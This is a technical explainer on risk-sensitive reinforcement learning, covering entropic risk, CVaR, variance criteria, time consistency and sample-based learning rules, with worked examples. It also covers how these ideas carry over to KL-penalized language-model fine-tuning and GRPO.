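# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and what carries over to language-model fine-tuning

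## What do risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and language-model fine-tuning each optimize?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Most of its methods look for the behavior with the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning instead optimizes a quantity that also depends on how outcomes spread around the average, so a safe choice and a gamble with the same average reward are valued differently. The subject developed in operations research, economics and control theory, and its usual examples are inventories, portfolios and robots.

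Developers of large language models also use reinforcement learning, late in training, to make a model's answers more helpful or more often correct. A few groups have used risk-sensitive objectives for this. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce rare toxic outputs. In *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to get a wider range of correct solutions to mathematics problems. Whether the older theory holds for language models depends on what each field optimizes, and their objectives differ more than their shared terms suggest.

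### Policies, returns and gradients

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition rule that gives the probability of every next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. One run of a policy from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward collected in it is the return:

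R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less, while γ = 1 makes all rewards count equally. Because a run involves chance, the return R is a random variable, and ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes its expected value E[R].

Expected value has a convenient property. Under mild technical conditions, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, set out, the best achievable value V satisfies an equation that looks only one step ahead:

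V(state) = max over actions of { reward + γ E[V(next state)] }

Dynamic programming can therefore find the best policy by working backwards from the values of later states. This policy needs only the current state to choose an action, and it never has to randomize.

When there are too many states for such a table of values, as there always are with text, practitioners adjust the parameters θ of a policy π by gradient ascent. For a single choice y with reward r(y), the gradient of the average reward is the sum of r(y)∇π(y) over all y. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), this sum equals the expectation of r(y)∇log π(y), which is called the policy gradient. Practitioners estimate it by sampling choices, and they raise the log-probability of each sampled choice in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward leaves the expectation unchanged, since ∇log π(y) averages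 to zero, and usually makes the estimate less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage.

### Six numbers for one distribution

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of returns into one number, which the policy should maximize. The mean is one such rule. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz motivate the others with a choice between a 5% chance of 1,000 and a sure 50. Both options have a mean of 50, but most people take the sure 50. For them, the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they would value as much as the gamble, is less than 50.

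Suppose a model's responses to a prompt earn a reward of −4 with probability 0.1 (a harmful answer), 1 with probability 0.6 (an adequate one) and 2 with probability 0.3 (a good one). Let α, the fraction of worst outcomes that the tail measures cover, be 0.2.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 × (−4) + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 | 0.80 |
| Variance | E[R²] − 0.80² = 3.40 − 0.64 | 2.76 |
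| Quantile (value at risk), α = 0.2 | lowest reward at which the cumulative probability reaches 0.2 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | (0.1 × (−4) + 0.1 × 1) / 0.2 | −1.50 |
| Entropic risk, β = 1 | log(0.1e⁻⁴ + 0.6e + 0.3e²) | 1.35 |
| Entropic risk, β = −1 | −log(0.1e⁴ + 0.6e⁻¹ + 0.3e⁻²) | −1.74 |

The quantile doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are. If the harmful answer scored −400, the quantile would still be 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Here the worst fifth consists of the harmful tenth and another tenth of adequate answers, so a harmful score of −400 would lower CVaR to −199.5.

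There is a trap in the definition. Many papers define CVaR as the average of all returns at or below the quantile, which is right only for continuous distributions. In the example that rule would average over 70% of the responses and give 0.29 instead of −1.50. A formula that works in every case is

CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }

and the quantile is one value of η that attains the maximum. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, state both versions and optimize the second. The distinction matters for language models because many graders award only 0 or 1.

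Entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], is the certainty equivalent of someone with exponential utility. The parameter β sets the attitude to risk: positive values are risk-seeking and negative ones risk-averse. As β tends to zero the measure returns to the mean, and at the two extremes it approaches the best reward (2 in the example) and the worst (−4). For small β it has a simple approximation. Expanding the exponential gives E[exp(βR)] ≈ 1 + βE[R] + β²E[R²]/2. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β leaves

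entropic risk ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance

with an error of order β², as Ma, Yu and Satir (2019), in *A Scheme for Dynamic Risk-Sensitive Sequential Decision Making*, note. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.938 against a true value of 0.922, and at β = −0.1 it gives 0.662 against 0.643. At β = 1 it fails badly: it gives 2.18, more than the best reward on offer. At β = −1 it gives −0.58 where the true figure is −1.74, because the rare −4 skews the distribution and the approximation leaves skewness out. What counts as a small β depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value of β copied from one experiment to another means little unless the rewards match.

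Howard and Matheson introduced the first risk-sensitive criterion for MDPs, exponential utility, in the 1972 paper that gave the field its name. Unlike most other criteria, it allows step-by-step planning. Markowitz introduced the trade-off between mean and variance to finance in 1952, but Sobel's formula for the variance of a discounted return dates from 1982. Rockafellar and Uryasev published the maximization formula for CVaR in 2000, and planning and gradient methods based on CVaR had appeared by 2015. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos gave distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole distribution of returns, its present form in 2017.

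### Fine-tuning as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and this process can be described as an MDP. In *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the prompt is the initial state, each later state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The reward usually arrives only at the end and scores the complete response. Because only the model's own tokens change the state, the whole process can be treated as one step. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), takes one action (the entire response) and collects one reward. The return is then the reward for that one response, with no discounting.

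Single-turn fine-tuning adds a charge for change. Training starts from a reference model π_ref, which has already learned to write sensible text, and the objective penalizes departures from it:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is a response that the model π samples, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own responses. The weight λ is the penalty per unit of divergence. Equivalently, fine-tuning maximizes the mean of a regularized reward, r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Unlike the usual reward in classical reinforcement learning, this one depends on the policy as well as on the outcome. Two models that give the same response to the same prompt receive different regularized rewards if one was more likely to give it.

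The objective has an exact solution when the model can represent any distribution over responses. For each prompt,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where the normalizer Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/λ) over the reference model's responses. The proof takes a few lines, and Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a version that uses nothing beyond the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Solve the formula for r, which gives r = λ log Z + λ log(π_opt/π_ref), and put this into the objective for an arbitrary model π. The terms in π_ref cancel, leaving

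objective for one prompt = λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The second term is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique best model and its value is λ log Z(x). Control theorists had this result by 2007, and Dymetman observes that the language-model literature largely rediscovered it.

Suppose the example distribution describes the reference model's rewards on one prompt, and λ = 1. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by e raised to its reward and renormalizes. The share of harmful answers falls from 10% to 0.05%, that of adequate ones falls from 60% to 42%, and that of good ones rises from 30% to 58%. Mean reward rises from 0.80 to 1.57, the divergence penalty is 0.23, and the net value is 1.35. This net value equals the entropic risk of the original distribution at β = 1, because the optimal value, λ log Z, is the entropic risk of the reference model's reward at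 β = 1/λ. The objective is still average reward minus a penalty, so the identity does not make standard fine-tuning risk-seeking about the trained model's own rewards.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it over several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and argue that it would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, since a language model should produce a range of good text. With the penalty, they interpret the reference model as a prior belief, the exponentiated reward as evidence, and fine-tuning as approximating the Bayesian posterior.

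It is less clear how much of this describes current practice, because λ is often tiny or zero. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) drops it because it did not improve performance. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, removing the penalty made training collapse when rewards came only at the end. Those models started from scratch, and the penalty tied them to the snapshot that had generated the latest samples, so the result supports limiting the size of each update but is little evidence for staying near a reference model.

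### Scoring responses in groups

Most recent work on reasoning models optimizes this objective with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants. Older fine-tuning methods trained a second network, the critic, to predict the reward and serve as a baseline; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets the two designs side by side. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from other answers to the same question. For each prompt the trainer samples N responses, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

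Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the N rewards) / (standard deviation of the N rewards)

Every token of the response receives that same advantage. If 2 of 8 responses are correct and the reward is 0 or 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 are correct or all 8 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round. Because one large batch of samples is often used for several updates, a clipping rule removes the incentive to push a response's probability far from what it was when the response was sampled.

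*DeepSeekMath* adds an estimate of the KL penalty to GRPO's training loss rather than to the rewards, so GRPO compares the N responses by their raw rewards. Liu and colleagues instead apply CVaR to the regularized reward. A risk measure can give different results on raw and regularized rewards.

The number of responses sampled per question and the value of λ vary between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question and λ = 0.04. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) uses the same λ but 8 responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, with λ = 0.001. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest model every 400 steps, over a run of 10,400 steps. With these replacements, the penalty slows the model's departure from its starting point but does not limit how far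 it can eventually move. If every 400-step stage reached its optimum, the exponents would add up, and after m stages the model would be the original reference reweighted by exp(mr/λ).

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what GRPO optimizes. Sun and colleagues, following Davis and Recht, show that for very large N, and without clipping or the KL penalty, GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, where p is the pass rate, the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. Plain policy gradient maximizes the average of p. GRPO therefore gives a prompt with a pass rate of 1% or 99% a weight of about 10, compared with 2 for a prompt at 50%. So the usual baseline in this literature optimizes something other than the mean reward even without an added risk measure. Jiang and colleagues leave out the division for a similar reason, citing earlier work that found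 it introduces bias.

### Where the randomness comes from

A risk measure matters only when outcomes vary, and in classical work they vary mainly because of the environment. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) uses a typical set-up, in which the same action in the same state can lead to different next states and rewards. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of how researchers build risk into test problems, gives the example of a slippery floor that sends a robot to an unintended place. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) adds random starting states and noise in rewards, observations and actions.

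In single-turn fine-tuning, state transitions are not random. When the model emits a token, that token joins the text with probability 1, as Chaudhary and colleagues state in their definition of the transition rule. Randomness comes only from the draw of the prompt, the model's own sampling, and any noise in the grader. A model that browses the web or talks with a user over many turns also faces an environment that can respond unpredictably.

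In fine-tuning, the randomly drawn prompt corresponds to a random starting state. The model has no influence over the prompt, but the trainer can choose which prompts to use and how heavily to weight them. Sun and colleagues regard this direct control as the feature that most distinguishes this kind of training from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Two answers from a language model to the same prompt earn different rewards mainly because the model samples its responses. Classical theory mostly leaves out this source of randomness. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define a policy as a rule that fixes one action for each history, and Ma and colleagues also consider only deterministic policies. A language model could eliminate the risk that comes from sampling. With an exact grader and no KL penalty, a model that always gave its best response to a prompt would maximize the mean, the quantile, CVaR and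 entropic risk for that prompt all at once. For a single prompt, then, these criteria can favor different models only if something, such as the penalty or the limits of the network, keeps the model from always giving its best response.

Suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 0.1. The reward of a random response to a random prompt then has variance 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from which prompt is drawn and 0.09 from sampling the response. Liu and colleagues measure risk separately for each prompt and then average, so only variation from sampling counts. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst episodes of a whole batch, which mixes both sources of variation.

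Graders add noise too, though less than one might expect. For mathematics and code, *DeepSeek-R1* uses fixed rules that give the same result every time, such as comparing the final answer with a known one or running a program against tests. Human judgment is much less stable. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model trained on such labels will normally give the same response the same score every time, so the annotators' noise becomes fixed error. Risk measures over returns don't protect against that error, because a response that the grader consistently overrates appears to carry no risk. Ma and colleagues make the corresponding distinction in classical work, between the inherent randomness of a process and uncertainty about the model of it, which robust control addresses.

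Bringing a classical risk measure into this setting therefore raises three questions. The first is whether the plan that is best when the prompt arrives is still best halfway through the response (time consistency), so that a method working token by token could find it. The second is whether the gradient can be estimated accurately, since training samples only N responses per prompt and a gradient computed from so few may be wrong even on average. The third is whether the trained model gives fewer terrible answers, finds more correct ones, or behaves much as it would have if trained to maximize the mean reward.

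## Why does exponential utility allow step-by-step planning?

Whether a plan made at the start is still the best one halfway through depends on the risk measure. Exponential utility is the most convenient case because a planner can work backwards from the last step, just as when maximizing the mean, without remembering what came before. This follows from an assumption about guaranteed amounts that Howard and Matheson (1972) made in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*.

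### The sure-amount assumption

Suppose someone values a gamble as much as a sure 40, which is called the gamble's certainty equivalent. Howard and Matheson assume that if every prize goes up by 10, the certainty equivalent also goes up by 10, to 50. They call this the delta property, according to the reading notes *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes* (2024). Only two kinds of utility function satisfy it.

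A utility function u assigns a utility to every total reward, and the certainty equivalent c of a gamble R solves u(c) = E[u(R)]. Now shift the function sideways by an amount Δ, so that the new utility of x is u(x + Δ). Under the assumption, the shifted function gives every gamble the same certainty equivalent as the original. Two utility functions that agree on every gamble can differ only in their zero point and their unit, so

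u(x + Δ) = a(Δ)u(x) + b(Δ)

Differentiating with respect to x gives u′(x + Δ) = a(Δ)u′(x), so the slope of u changes by the same factor over every interval of length Δ. Only an exponential function has this property, so the slope is proportional to exp(βx) for some β. If β = 0, the slope is constant, utility is linear and the certainty equivalent is the mean. For any other β, utility is exponential and the certainty equivalent is the entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

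Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the usual measure of risk aversion, −u″/u′, equals −β at every level of wealth. This probably doesn't describe people well, since a rich person usually minds a gamble over 100 less than a poor person does. But it is very useful for planning, because rewards already collected act like extra wealth and so don't change the agent's attitude to later risks.

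### Planning backwards

Take an episode with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. An action in state s earns r and leads to a random next state s′, after which the rest of the episode earns R′. The exponential of a sum is a product, so

E[exp(β(r + R′))] = exp(βr) × E[exp(βR′)]

The reward already earned is a common factor, and it can't change the ranking of the options that remain. If V(s′) is the best entropic risk attainable from s′, then exp(βV(s′)) can stand in for everything that happens after s′. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the backward recursion:

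V(s) = max over actions of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV(s′))] }

with V = 0 after the last step. Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, work with the same equation before taking logarithms, where present and future multiply instead of adding.

Suppose β = −1 in a two-step problem with two routes. The first route gives a certain reward of 1.5 and ends. The second starts with a coin flip that gives 0 or 4, then offers a choice between a certain 1 and another flip that gives 0 or 3. Planning starts from that last choice. The 0-or-3 flip has a mean of 1.5, but its entropic risk is −log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻³) = 0.645, so the certain 1 is better. The 0-or-4 flip is worth −log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻⁴) = 0.675. The second route is therefore better, because it is worth 1 + 0.675 = 1.675, compared with 1.5 for the first.

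A planner who instead compared complete plans for this route, each evaluated once on the total reward, would find the following.

| Choice after winning 0 | Choice after winning 4 | Entropic risk of the total |
|---|---|---|
| sure 1 | sure 1 | 1.675 |
| sure 1 | flip | 1.667 |
| flip | sure 1 | 1.325 |
| flip | flip | 1.320 |

Under exponential utility, the best complete plan takes the sure 1 whatever the first flip gives, and the planner still prefers the sure 1 on reaching the second step. Under square-root utility, the best choice depends on the first flip. After winning 4, the sure 1 gives a utility of √5 = 2.24 and the flip gives (√4 + √7)/2 = 2.32, so the flip is better. After winning 0, the sure 1 is better because it gives 1 and the flip gives only 0.87. This planner is still time-consistent, since the plan made at the start prescribes the same choices, but it has to include the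 reward so far in its state, which is called state augmentation. Among curved utility functions, only the exponential avoids this, and a later theorem rules out other continuous criteria as well. The KL-regularized objective used in fine-tuning obeys a recursion of the same form, with tokens as steps.

Howard and Matheson also treat processes that never end. The total then grows without limit, so they maximize the certainty equivalent gained per step, g. For a fixed policy, let pᵢⱼ be the probability of moving from state i to state j and rᵢⱼ the reward for that move. The matrix with entries pᵢⱼ exp(βrᵢⱼ) carries exponential utility one step back, and its largest eigenvalue ρ sets the long-run growth, so g = (1/β) log ρ. Their policy iteration alternates between two operations. It first evaluates the present policy by solving

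exp(β(g + vᵢ)) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ exp(β(rᵢⱼ + vⱼ))

for g and the relative values v, with one of the v's set to zero. Then, in every state, it switches to the action with the highest (1/β) log Σⱼ pᵢⱼ exp(β(rᵢⱼ + vⱼ)).

The per-step gain g depends on whether low rewards come in runs. A process that gives a reward of 0 or 4 on an independent coin flip at each step has g = 0.675 at β = −1. A second process has a bad state with reward 0 and a good state with reward 4, and at each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Its average reward is also 2 per step, but its g is only 0.105 because long stretches in the bad state are more likely.

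### What discounting breaks

With a discount factor below 1, the total is r + γR′ and the exponent becomes βr + βγR′. The future now enters with risk parameter βγ instead of β. Writing V(s; β) for the best value at risk parameter β,

V(s; β) = max over actions of { r(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βγV(s′; βγ))] }

The value at β thus depends on the value at βγ, which depends on the value at βγ², and so on. At step t the planner's risk parameter is βγᵗ. Jaquette's *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) showed that an optimal policy for this objective may have to be nonstationary, using different rules at different times even though the problem doesn't change. Chung and Sobel (1987) showed that the best policy for the same discounted problem depends only on the current state and the time.

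Suppose the earlier choice, a sure 1 or a coin flip for 0 or 3, comes up at every step forever, with β = −1 and γ = 0.9. The flip is better whenever the risk parameter is between −0.481 and 0. Discounting makes later stakes smaller, and exponential utility values small gambles at almost their mean, so the flip eventually becomes the better choice. Counting steps from 0, the effective risk parameter at step t is −0.9ᵗ. Since 0.9⁶ = 0.531 and 0.9⁷ = 0.478, the best plan takes the sure 1 for the first seven steps and flips the coin from then on. The entropic risk of its discounted return is 11.10, compared with 10 for always taking the sure 1 and 9.95 for always flipping.

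The planner can follow this plan only if it tracks elapsed time. A planner that reached the eighth step and applied β = −1 afresh would go back to the sure 1. State augmentation again solves the problem, this time by adding the elapsed time, or equivalently the current value of βγᵗ, to the state.

The non-stationary part of a plan can be short. Jaquette proved that some optimal policy eventually settles on one rule, but Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* that the time this takes usually depends on unknown features of the problem. In *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026), Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner prove that a single rule is optimal from the start when β is close enough to zero. In the coin example, this holds for β between −0.481 and 0. *Approximate Solution of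 Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, by Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, gives algorithms that compute values for each state at β, βγ, βγ² and so on, with an explicit stopping rule. The resulting policy changes only during the first N steps, and N grows with the logarithm of the inverse error tolerance. The exact discounted problem can therefore be solved to any desired accuracy, though greater accuracy requires a longer table.

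### Keeping the risk parameter fixed

Porteus had suggested a simpler recursion in 1975. It uses the same β at every step:

U(s) = max over actions of { r(s, a) + γ(1/β) log E[exp(βU(s′))] }

This nested risk criterion takes a certainty equivalent at each step, applied to a value that already includes the certainty equivalents of later steps. The static criterion instead takes one certainty equivalent of the whole discounted return.

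In *Beyond Expectation*, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) prove that the nested recursion is a γ-contraction for both positive and negative β. By the delta property, adding d to every outcome adds exactly d to the certainty equivalent. If two guesses at U differ by at most d in every state, their certainty equivalents therefore also differ by at most d, and discounting reduces that bound to γd. Repeating the recursion thus converges to the same solution from any starting guess, and a single stationary policy attains it. Thoppe and colleagues, building on Porteus, had already proved the risk-averse half of the result.

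This solution, however, optimizes the nested criterion rather than the static one. In the repeated coin example, a planner with β fixed at −1 always takes the sure 1, which is worth 10 under the static criterion, although 11.10 is achievable. Part of that loss comes from restricting the planner to a stationary policy, but Thoppe and colleagues show that the best stationary policy under the nested criterion also need not be the best one under the static criterion.

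For negative β the nested value is never higher than the static one, because the nested criterion applies full risk aversion to later steps. For positive β it is never lower. Thoppe and colleagues give an example with β = −0.1 and γ = 0.9 in which a safe action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state with a reward of −10 at every step forever, a discounted loss of 100. On average the risky action is slightly better, 0.917 against 0.826. Its value is −47.59 under the nested criterion, compared with 0 for the safe action. Under the static criterion, taking the risk once and playing safe afterwards is worth −43.07. The safe action is therefore better under both criteria, and a 1% chance of losing 100 counts as nearly half that loss, so β = −0.1 is strongly risk-averse when returns can reach −100.

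Jonnalagadda and colleagues bound the gap between the two values for a fixed policy by

|β| γ (range of U)² / (8(1 − γ²))

where the range of U is the difference between its highest and lowest values across states. The gap disappears when transitions are deterministic, and shrinks in proportion to β as β approaches zero. For long horizons the bound says little if nothing is known about U beyond the size of the rewards. With rewards that vary by at most 1 and β = −0.1, it allows a gap of 5.9 at γ = 0.9, where returns can differ by at most 10. At γ = 0.99 it allows a gap of about 6,200, where returns can differ by at most 100. Thoppe and colleagues have a more encouraging result for a narrower class of problems. If rewards are never negative and every policy reliably brings the process to an end, the optimal values of the two criteria come together as γ approaches 1. A long horizon alone therefore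 need not make the nested criterion a bad substitute.

### Luck as an opponent or an ally

Entropic risk has a second description, which explains why a single criterion can express both caution and optimism. Let p be the true distribution of outcomes, and let p_β be the tilted distribution that multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(βR) and renormalizes. The algebra used earlier for the KL-penalized objective of fine-tuning, with 1/β in place of λ, gives for any distribution q

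entropic risk = E_q[R] − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p) + (1/β) KL(q ‖ p_β)

The last term vanishes when q = p_β and otherwise has the same sign as β. It follows that

for β > 0: entropic risk = max over q of { E_q[R] − (1/β) KL(q ‖ p) }

for β < 0: entropic risk = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/|β|) KL(q ‖ p) }

This is the Donsker-Varadhan formula. With negative β, the decision maker behaves like a pessimist facing an adversary who can replace the true odds with worse ones, subject to a penalty proportional to the divergence between the two. With positive β, the decision maker behaves like an optimist who can choose more favorable odds, subject to the same kind of penalty. In both cases, a larger |β| reduces the penalty per unit of divergence.

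In the earlier example, responses earn −4, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. At β = −1, the adversary raises the share of harmful answers from 10% to 95%, which lowers the mean from 0.80 to −3.76. Adding the penalty of 2.02 for this change gives the entropic risk of −1.74. The adversary has little effect when outcomes vary little. Jonnalagadda and colleagues show that entropic risk differs from the mean by at most |β| × (range of returns)²/8. For a reward of 0 or 1 and β = ±0.1, that is at most 0.0125.

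In a sequential problem, the adversary can change the probabilities of the next state at every step. For average cost, the lecture notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* identify the resulting equation as that of a two-player stochastic game. The divergence between two distributions over whole episodes equals the sum of the expected divergences at each step. An adversary who chooses all the changes in advance therefore incurs the same total penalty as one who makes the same changes step by step, which is another way to see why the undiscounted plan is time-consistent.

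With discounting, the adversaries in the static and nested criteria behave differently. Under the static criterion, later rewards shrink but the penalty for changing the probabilities does not, so the adversary changes them less and less over time. The nested criterion discounts the penalty too, so its adversary stays just as active. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give the corresponding formula for a wider family of risk measures, with other divergences in place of KL, and connect it to robust control.

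The optimistic reading needs more care because a risk-seeking planner cannot control random outcomes unless the randomness comes from its own sampling. When it comes from elsewhere, the planner may commit to a gamble that is worth taking only under the tilted odds.

### Learning from samples

Planning requires the transition probabilities, but a learner observes only individual transitions. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates the return from each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry a little toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. The same approach fails for the entropic recursion because the logarithm is outside the expectation. With one sample of s′, (1/β) log exp(βV(s′)) equals V(s′), so the risk parameter β cancels and the learner converges to the ordinary mean.

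Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, avoided the logarithm by learning the exponential directly. In terms of rewards and for negative β, the rule is

X(s, a) ← X(s, a) + step × [ exp(βr) min X(s′, a′) / X(s₀, a₀) − X(s, a) ]

The formula takes a minimum over a′ because a smaller exponential means a higher certainty equivalent when β is negative. The expectation is now the outermost operation, so one sample gives an unbiased target. Dividing by the entry for an arbitrary fixed reference pair (s₀, a₀) keeps the table from growing or shrinking without limit, and that entry converges to exp(βg). Borkar's algorithm therefore maximizes Howard and Matheson's certainty equivalent per step, and he proved that it converges with probability one when the number of states is finite.

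Thoppe and colleagues adapted the idea to discounted problems. Their table estimates exp(βQ/γ), and their target is exp(βr/γ) × (min X(s′, a′))^γ, where the power γ applies the discount. The method converges to the nested solution, not the static one. The drawback of all such tables is the size of the numbers. In the example with the 1% disaster, the upper bound on the entries is more than four billion times the lower bound. Thoppe and colleagues also offer a version that keeps Q on its ordinary scale and uses a second, faster-moving table to average the exponentials before taking the logarithm.

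Jonnalagadda and colleagues also tried to avoid the logarithm, by replacing it with the Donsker-Varadhan lower bound and a learned model q of the next state. The bound is exact only if q equals the tilted distribution, but their training rule fits q to the true distribution. According to their analysis, a perfectly fitted model then yields ordinary mean-value learning on a reward that includes an entropy term. In reward units, this term is −γ/β times the entropy of the next state. When β is negative, the term is a bonus for unpredictable transitions, which is inappropriate for cautious planning.

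This makes their experiments harder to interpret, because they used the sampled method, not the policy iteration that the contraction result supports. In a grid world with a cliff, their cautious agent took longer and more variable routes (17.0 steps on average) than the risk-seeking one (15.0). This is consistent with caution, but an entropy bonus could have a similar effect. Borkar's algorithm produced the same ordering, so the difference may still reflect the agents' attitudes to risk.

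Mihatsch and Neuneier gave up exponential utility altogether. They objected that it offered no obvious way to learn without a model, in the same year that Borkar published one. Their 2002 method leaves the returns alone and reweights the prediction error, δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + step × (1 + κ)δ if δ is positive, or step × (1 − κ)δ if δ is negative

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1, and negative values are risk-averse (the original uses the opposite sign). At κ = −0.5, a disappointment moves the estimate three times as far as a pleasant surprise of the same size. The estimate settles at the value where the weighted surprises and disappointments balance, which statisticians call an expectile. For the flip that pays 0 or 3, the estimate is 0.75, so this learner also prefers the sure 1. As κ approaches −1, the estimate approaches the worst-case value. The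 method uses no exponentials, converges with probability one under the usual conditions, and makes the same choices when every reward is doubled.

In return, the learner gives up a simple objective for the whole episode. With two independent coin flips in sequence, each paying 0 or 3, the step-by-step method gives a value of 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, while the expectile of their total at the same κ is 2.0. The step-by-step method thus penalizes risk more heavily than the same measure applied to the total, even without discounting. Under entropic risk, the two calculations agree.

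*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* generalizes the method by passing the prediction error through a utility function, of which the two-slope rule is one case. With the function (exp(βδ) − 1)/β, the average update is zero when

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log E[exp(β(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)))]

When γ = 1, this is the entropic recursion in a form that a learner can apply using single samples. When γ < 1, it is the nested criterion with βγ in place of β.

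## Why is it hard to trade average return against variance?

Exponential utility is convenient for planners, but few people have a feel for what a given β means. It is easier to say how much average return one would give up for less variation, and the usual measure of variation is variance. The trade-off is common in finance, and Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, lists uses outside finance. The variance of waiting times measures how fairly a queue treats its customers, and the variance of output measures the consistency of a factory's products or the stability of a power grid. The score to maximize is

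mean − (|β|/2) × variance

with β negative. For small β this approximates entropic risk. If returns follow a normal distribution, the two criteria rank policies identically, as Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022), in *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem*, note. They behave very differently, however, once an agent has to plan over several steps.

### Computing the variance of a fixed policy

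Sobel (1982), in *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, showed how to calculate the variance without simulating anything. Let v(s) be the mean return from state s under a fixed policy. The return varies because the next state s′ is random and because of what happens after s′, and the two contributions add:

Var(s) = variance over s′ of [r + γv(s′)] + γ² E[Var(s′)]

Once v is known, this is a system of linear equations, one for each state.

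In Sobel's numerical example, γ = 0.5 and an agent can either collect 1.5 at every step or wait. Collecting has a certain return of 3. Waiting pays nothing, but each step has a 20% chance of leading to a state that pays 10 forever, which is worth 20. The mean return from waiting is 3.33. The first term of the variance formula is 11.11 and the second is 0.25 × 0.8 × Var = 0.2 Var, so the variance is 11.11/(1 − 0.2) = 13.89. At β = −1, which subtracts half the variance from the mean, waiting scores −3.61 and collecting scores 3.

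Evaluating one policy is therefore easy, but finding the best one is harder because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and dynamic programming fails. Dynamic programming requires that improving the later part of a plan never makes the whole plan worse, and Sobel gives a counterexample for variance. Again with γ = 0.5, state A gives no reward and state B gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 2. From A the agent can stay forever, for a return of 0, or move to B, for a return of 1. Both options have zero variance because neither involves chance. Suppose a random first step comes before this choice, leading from A to B with probability a and otherwise leaving the agent in A. If the agent's policy is then to stay in A, the return is 1 or 0 and its variance is a(1 − a). If its policy is to move to B, the return is 1 or 0.5 and the variance is only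 a quarter as large. The variance of a whole plan depends on how far apart the means of its branches are, so the variances of the branches aren't enough to determine it.

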